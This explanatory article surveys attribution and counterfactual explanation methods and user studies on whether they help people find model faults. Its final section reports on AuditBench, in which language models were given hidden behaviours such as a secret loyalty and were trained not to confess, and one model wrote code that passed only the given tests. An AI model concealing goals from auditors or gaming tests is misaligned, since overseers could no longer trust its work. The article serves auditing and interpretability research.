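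An attribution ranking can accurately describe a model and still change when that model is retrained. This may not be a problem for someone auditing one deployed model. It matters more to people who receive a reason for a decision. In a simulation with 6,602 rejected loan applicants, the main reason given to 43% of them depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used.

Correlations between inputs can also mislead users who use a model to learn about the world. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second sensor has no statistical relation to the signal, but it gets a non-zero attribution because the model uses it. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, integrated gradients, SHAP, LRP and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to such variables,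 called suppressors. The attribution is right about the model, since changing the second reading changes the output, but a user would be wrong to conclude that the second sensor detects the signal.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the loan applicant, this means choosing a range of permitted changes, sampling from it and recording the decisions. If 1% of the permitted changes would reverse the decision, 300 random samples would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

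Changes that reverse a model's decision take more samples to find when they are rarer. If only 0.1% of the permitted changes would reverse it, a 95% chance of finding one requires about 3,000 random samples. At 0.069 seconds per forward pass, which Liu and colleagues measured for a Llama 3.2 model, one explanation would take about three and a half minutes. For text, the user also has to choose which replacement words or edits to sample, and the quality of the answer depends on that choice.

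Defining an attribution question is harder for a model that writes text, because each new token becomes part of its input. Nguyen lists five things to specify: the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output of interest, the generation process and the parts of the input that may receive attribution. When OLMoE answered factual questions, its own earlier output received 29% of the attribution for the next token, and the user's question received 25%. Much of the rest went to formatting tokens.

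The question may have determined the model's own words, so these figures don't mean that the question mattered less than those words. When Nguyen held the generated text fixed and measured attribution only for the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. Switching between the logit, the probability and the log-probability of the same token also changed the ranking, with correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62.

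Another option is to train the explanation for the question. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, do this for components inside a language model, such as attention heads and neurons. Each component i has a learned score s_i. At every training step, the method picks a random number k and computes

m_i = σ(s_i + c_k)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the method chooses c_k so that the values m_i add up to k. A component with m_i near 1 works as usual, while one with m_i near 0 takes its value from a contrasting input. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer as well as possible. Because k varies, the result is a single ranking that works for small and large sets of components.

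The method is neither complete nor linear in the theorem's sense, since only the order of its scores matters. It leads the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark also replaces low-ranked components with values from a contrasting input and checks whether the model keeps its original preference, so it tests almost the same thing the method is trained to do. The result doesn't show that the method's ranking would work for a different task, such as choosing which component to change to get a particular new answer.

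## Whether these explanations help people find faults

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be of little use to the person reading it. Researchers measure usefulness by giving explanations to people or AI agents and checking whether the explanations help them find faults, predict the model's outputs or make better decisions.

An early demonstration of LIME showed that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Snow was a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Cases like this suggested that explanations could help people find faults, but other studies found that practitioners struggled to use them this way. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tried to resolve the conflict by separating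 spurious signals that the user already suspects from those the user doesn't.

### Spurious signals that nobody suspects

They trained convolutional networks, an older type of image model, to classify hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as spurious if adding the signal to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the marked class, and as normal if it moved less than 10%.

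They then compared saliency maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table shows the similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) for models that relied on the tag and for normal models that ignored it:

| Method | Hands, tag used | Hands, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
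| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether the model relied on it or ignored it. On dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better when the model ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault until the user removes the tag and runs the model again. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on the blurred background.

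An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images to inspect. On untagged hand X-rays, the similarity between maps from spurious and normal models was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps would not alert the engineer. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But an engineer could notice the difference only by comparing them with a normal model's maps, which someone auditing a single model doesn't have.

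The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), with 3 as the midpoint. The median rating for the spurious model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants knew about possible spurious signals. Only TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on concepts that the user names in advance, lowered the median to 2, and only when participants knew about the possible signals.

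*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown spurious signals, and proposes a score for comparing all types of method on this task. A good score would not show whether a person would notice the signal.

### Planted faults and a simple baseline

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, gave attribution methods an easier task, using images that already contained the cause of the fault. They planted trojans in ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. A trojan is a hidden association that makes a model give a wrong answer when a trigger appears. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the model label the photograph a bullfrog 96% of the time.

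They tested 16 attribution methods on images with patches like this one, using ResNet-50 and an older network, VGG-19. For 100 images, they measured the correlation between each map and the location of the patch. Their baseline was an edge detector, which doesn't use the model. Only occlusion beat it consistently. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The other ten, including integrated gradients and LRP, did not.

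This test suits occlusion, which covers regions of the image much like the planted patches. It also gives a lower score to a map that highlights only the part of the patch that triggers the model, such as the emoji's mouth. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion works poorly for very small features, very large features and combinations of features. They also warn that trojans create unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

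Someone who has these images might not need a map, because a photograph with an emoji on it and the label "bullfrog" already suggests the cause. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine tools that generate possible triggers without any example of the real one. They asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options. Even with the best tool, people chose correctly less than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

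### Conditions for success

According to Adebayo and colleagues, attributions can confirm that a model relies on a visible signal if the user computes them for inputs that contain the signal and for the class that the signal favours. The wolf classifier and the question classifier that misused the name "charles" both met these conditions. In the wolf example, people could also easily recognise snow as irrelevant.

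Users can sometimes find a fault they didn't already suspect. MiCE could expose the film-review classifier's reliance on numerical ratings because ordinary reviews contained them. But a counterfactual for an untagged X-ray could reveal reliance on the hospital tag only if the search happened to add one.

Attributions can also guide a search for faults. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have used them to find small changes of wording that make a language model fail. Here, a misleading score wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion, because the researcher runs the model on every candidate change.

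### Predicting what the model will do

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this test with 32 undergraduates, a recurrent network that classified film reviews, and a small network that predicted income from a table of personal data. Neither model was a transformer.

In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and made another round of predictions. In the other test, students predicted how the model would respond to an edited input, before and after seeing an explanation of its response to the original input. Hase and Bansal balanced the examples so that students couldn't succeed by guessing the true label.

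The explanations came from LIME, Anchor, Prototype, Decision Boundary and a combination of all four. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, such as the presence of a certain word. Prototype shows a similar known case. Decision Boundary is a counterfactual method that shows a series of edits leading to a different output. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns of results group the responses by type of data, and the last two group the same responses by test.

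| Explanation | Text | Tables | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes, LIME on tables and Prototype on edited inputs, were statistically significant. In twenty comparisons, one significant result is expected by chance. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the results don't rule out useful effects for the other methods.

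An attribution can fail to show that an edit will change a model's output. In one example, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but its output became negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with other words. LIME had given each of these words a weight below 0.04, so a reader would expect the edits to make no difference. The counterfactual method showed a different set of edits that also reversed the output, but students couldn't easily tell whether the two sets were alike in the way that mattered, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

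Students rated the explanations from 1 to 7, but higher ratings didn't reliably go with correct predictions, so the ratings were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were.

### How people use counterfactual explanations

Hase and Bansal tested both an attribution method, LIME, and a counterfactual method. LIME had the higher estimate on text and on tables, but the margins of error are too wide to say which method was better.

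*Beyond Attribution* (2024) reports a clearer result in favour of counterfactuals. Participants saw concept-based explanations of an image classifier and predicted whether its label would change for altered images. With counterfactuals, they chose to make a prediction 6.8% more often than with attributions, and their predictions were 14.2% more accurate. However, the question had the same form as a counterfactual explanation, which gave counterfactuals an advantage. Someone who wants to know which part of an image the model used might do better with an attribution.

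*Comparables XAI* (2026) cites experiments in which people understood changes of category in a counterfactual better than changes of number. A change from "rented" to "owned" may therefore be easier to use than a change in income from £30,000 to £45,000. Counterfactuals about the past ("if you had earned more, the bank would have approved the loan") and about the future ("if you earn more, the bank will approve it") were equally helpful.

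A person may not choose the nearest counterfactual. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gave 41 people realistic credit applications over two days, and the results support measuring how difficult a change is separately for each person. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) notes that many user studies compare counterfactuals only with no explanation, so those studies can't show which kind of explanation works best.

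### Accepting right and wrong advice

People also use explanations to decide whether to follow a model's recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 participants. In two of the tasks, a RoBERTa classifier recommended a sentiment label for reviews of beer or books and displayed its confidence. Some participants also saw highlights selected by LIME. The third task used logic questions from a law school admission test, and experts wrote the explanations. The model was about as accurate as people on all three tasks, so participants could not get the best result by just following it.

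On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlights for the recommended label reached 88%, which was not a significant difference.

This average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more likely to accept it, which raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. Replacing LIME's highlights with an expert's did not significantly improve accuracy on reviews, so poor attributions were not the only problem.

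Book reviews were an exception, since highlights for the model's recommended label raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. People could easily spot most of the model's mistakes on this task, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the model less. Explanations may therefore be most useful where people can already judge the answer and so need the least help.

### Misreading heatmaps

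A heatmap can also mislead because the words themselves affect how people read its colours. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short reviews with each word coloured according to a random score. They asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to the model.

Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with a word's length up to about eight characters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings, and words in long sentences got lower ones. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter.

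Word length also affected ratings in a German study with 25 people and in a study with 60 people that used integrated gradients instead of random scores. Other effects were less consistent. For example, a word's position in the sentence mattered only in the German study. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length.

Neighbouring words also distort how people read heatmaps. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, because people read the two words as a unit. A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With SHAP scores, neighbours again influenced the ratings, but the effects of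 left and right neighbours followed a different pattern. Jacovi and colleagues therefore question whether heatmaps should score single words.

Readers who dismiss punctuation could miss real effects in current language models. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that high attributions on models' written reasoning often fell on whitespace and delimiters. For one model, 29.5% of indent tokens had scores in the top 5%. These scores are not necessarily errors, since in one case an intervention at an indent token changed how directly the model went on to say that someone had treated a user unfairly.

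### Diagnosing and auditing language models

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to diagnose failures of small Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. They located the first wrong token in each response and explained the difference between its logit and the logit of an alternative token that would have led to a correct answer.

The researchers found a suitable pair of tokens for only about a fifth of 926 failures. The share was 41% for mathematics and 17% for agentic tasks, where inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens. Even in these cases, the attributions were informative for only some failures. Before the method can be used, someone must also establish where the response went wrong, which took four language models and human reviewers.

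*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) applies attribution to internal features to study misaligned outputs. This approach also starts from a failure that developers have already seen.

People who audit AI agents often need to find out which earlier message or document led to an action. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a method for doing this when the agent's model is inaccessible. An auditor asks about one aspect of the action, and the method combines gradients from small open models with a measure of how relevant each earlier passage is to the question. It recovered sources accurately on the paper's own benchmark and worked on two others. Because the gradients come from the small models, they can show what probably prompted the action but not how the agent's own model computed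 it.

Finding a behaviour that nobody has reported is harder. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could discover behaviours planted in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 behaviours included flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. The researchers had also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses.

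With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many text openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. In this benchmark they listed the most active internal features without measuring how much those features influenced an output, and none of the 13 tool configurations used gradient attributions or attribution graphs. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether centrality scores or saliency maps help in an audit.

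Internal features helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy. Two tools that only generated prompts did better still, with 15 of 16.

Even relevant evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which were closely related to the fault. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model was cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make better use of what a tool reveals.
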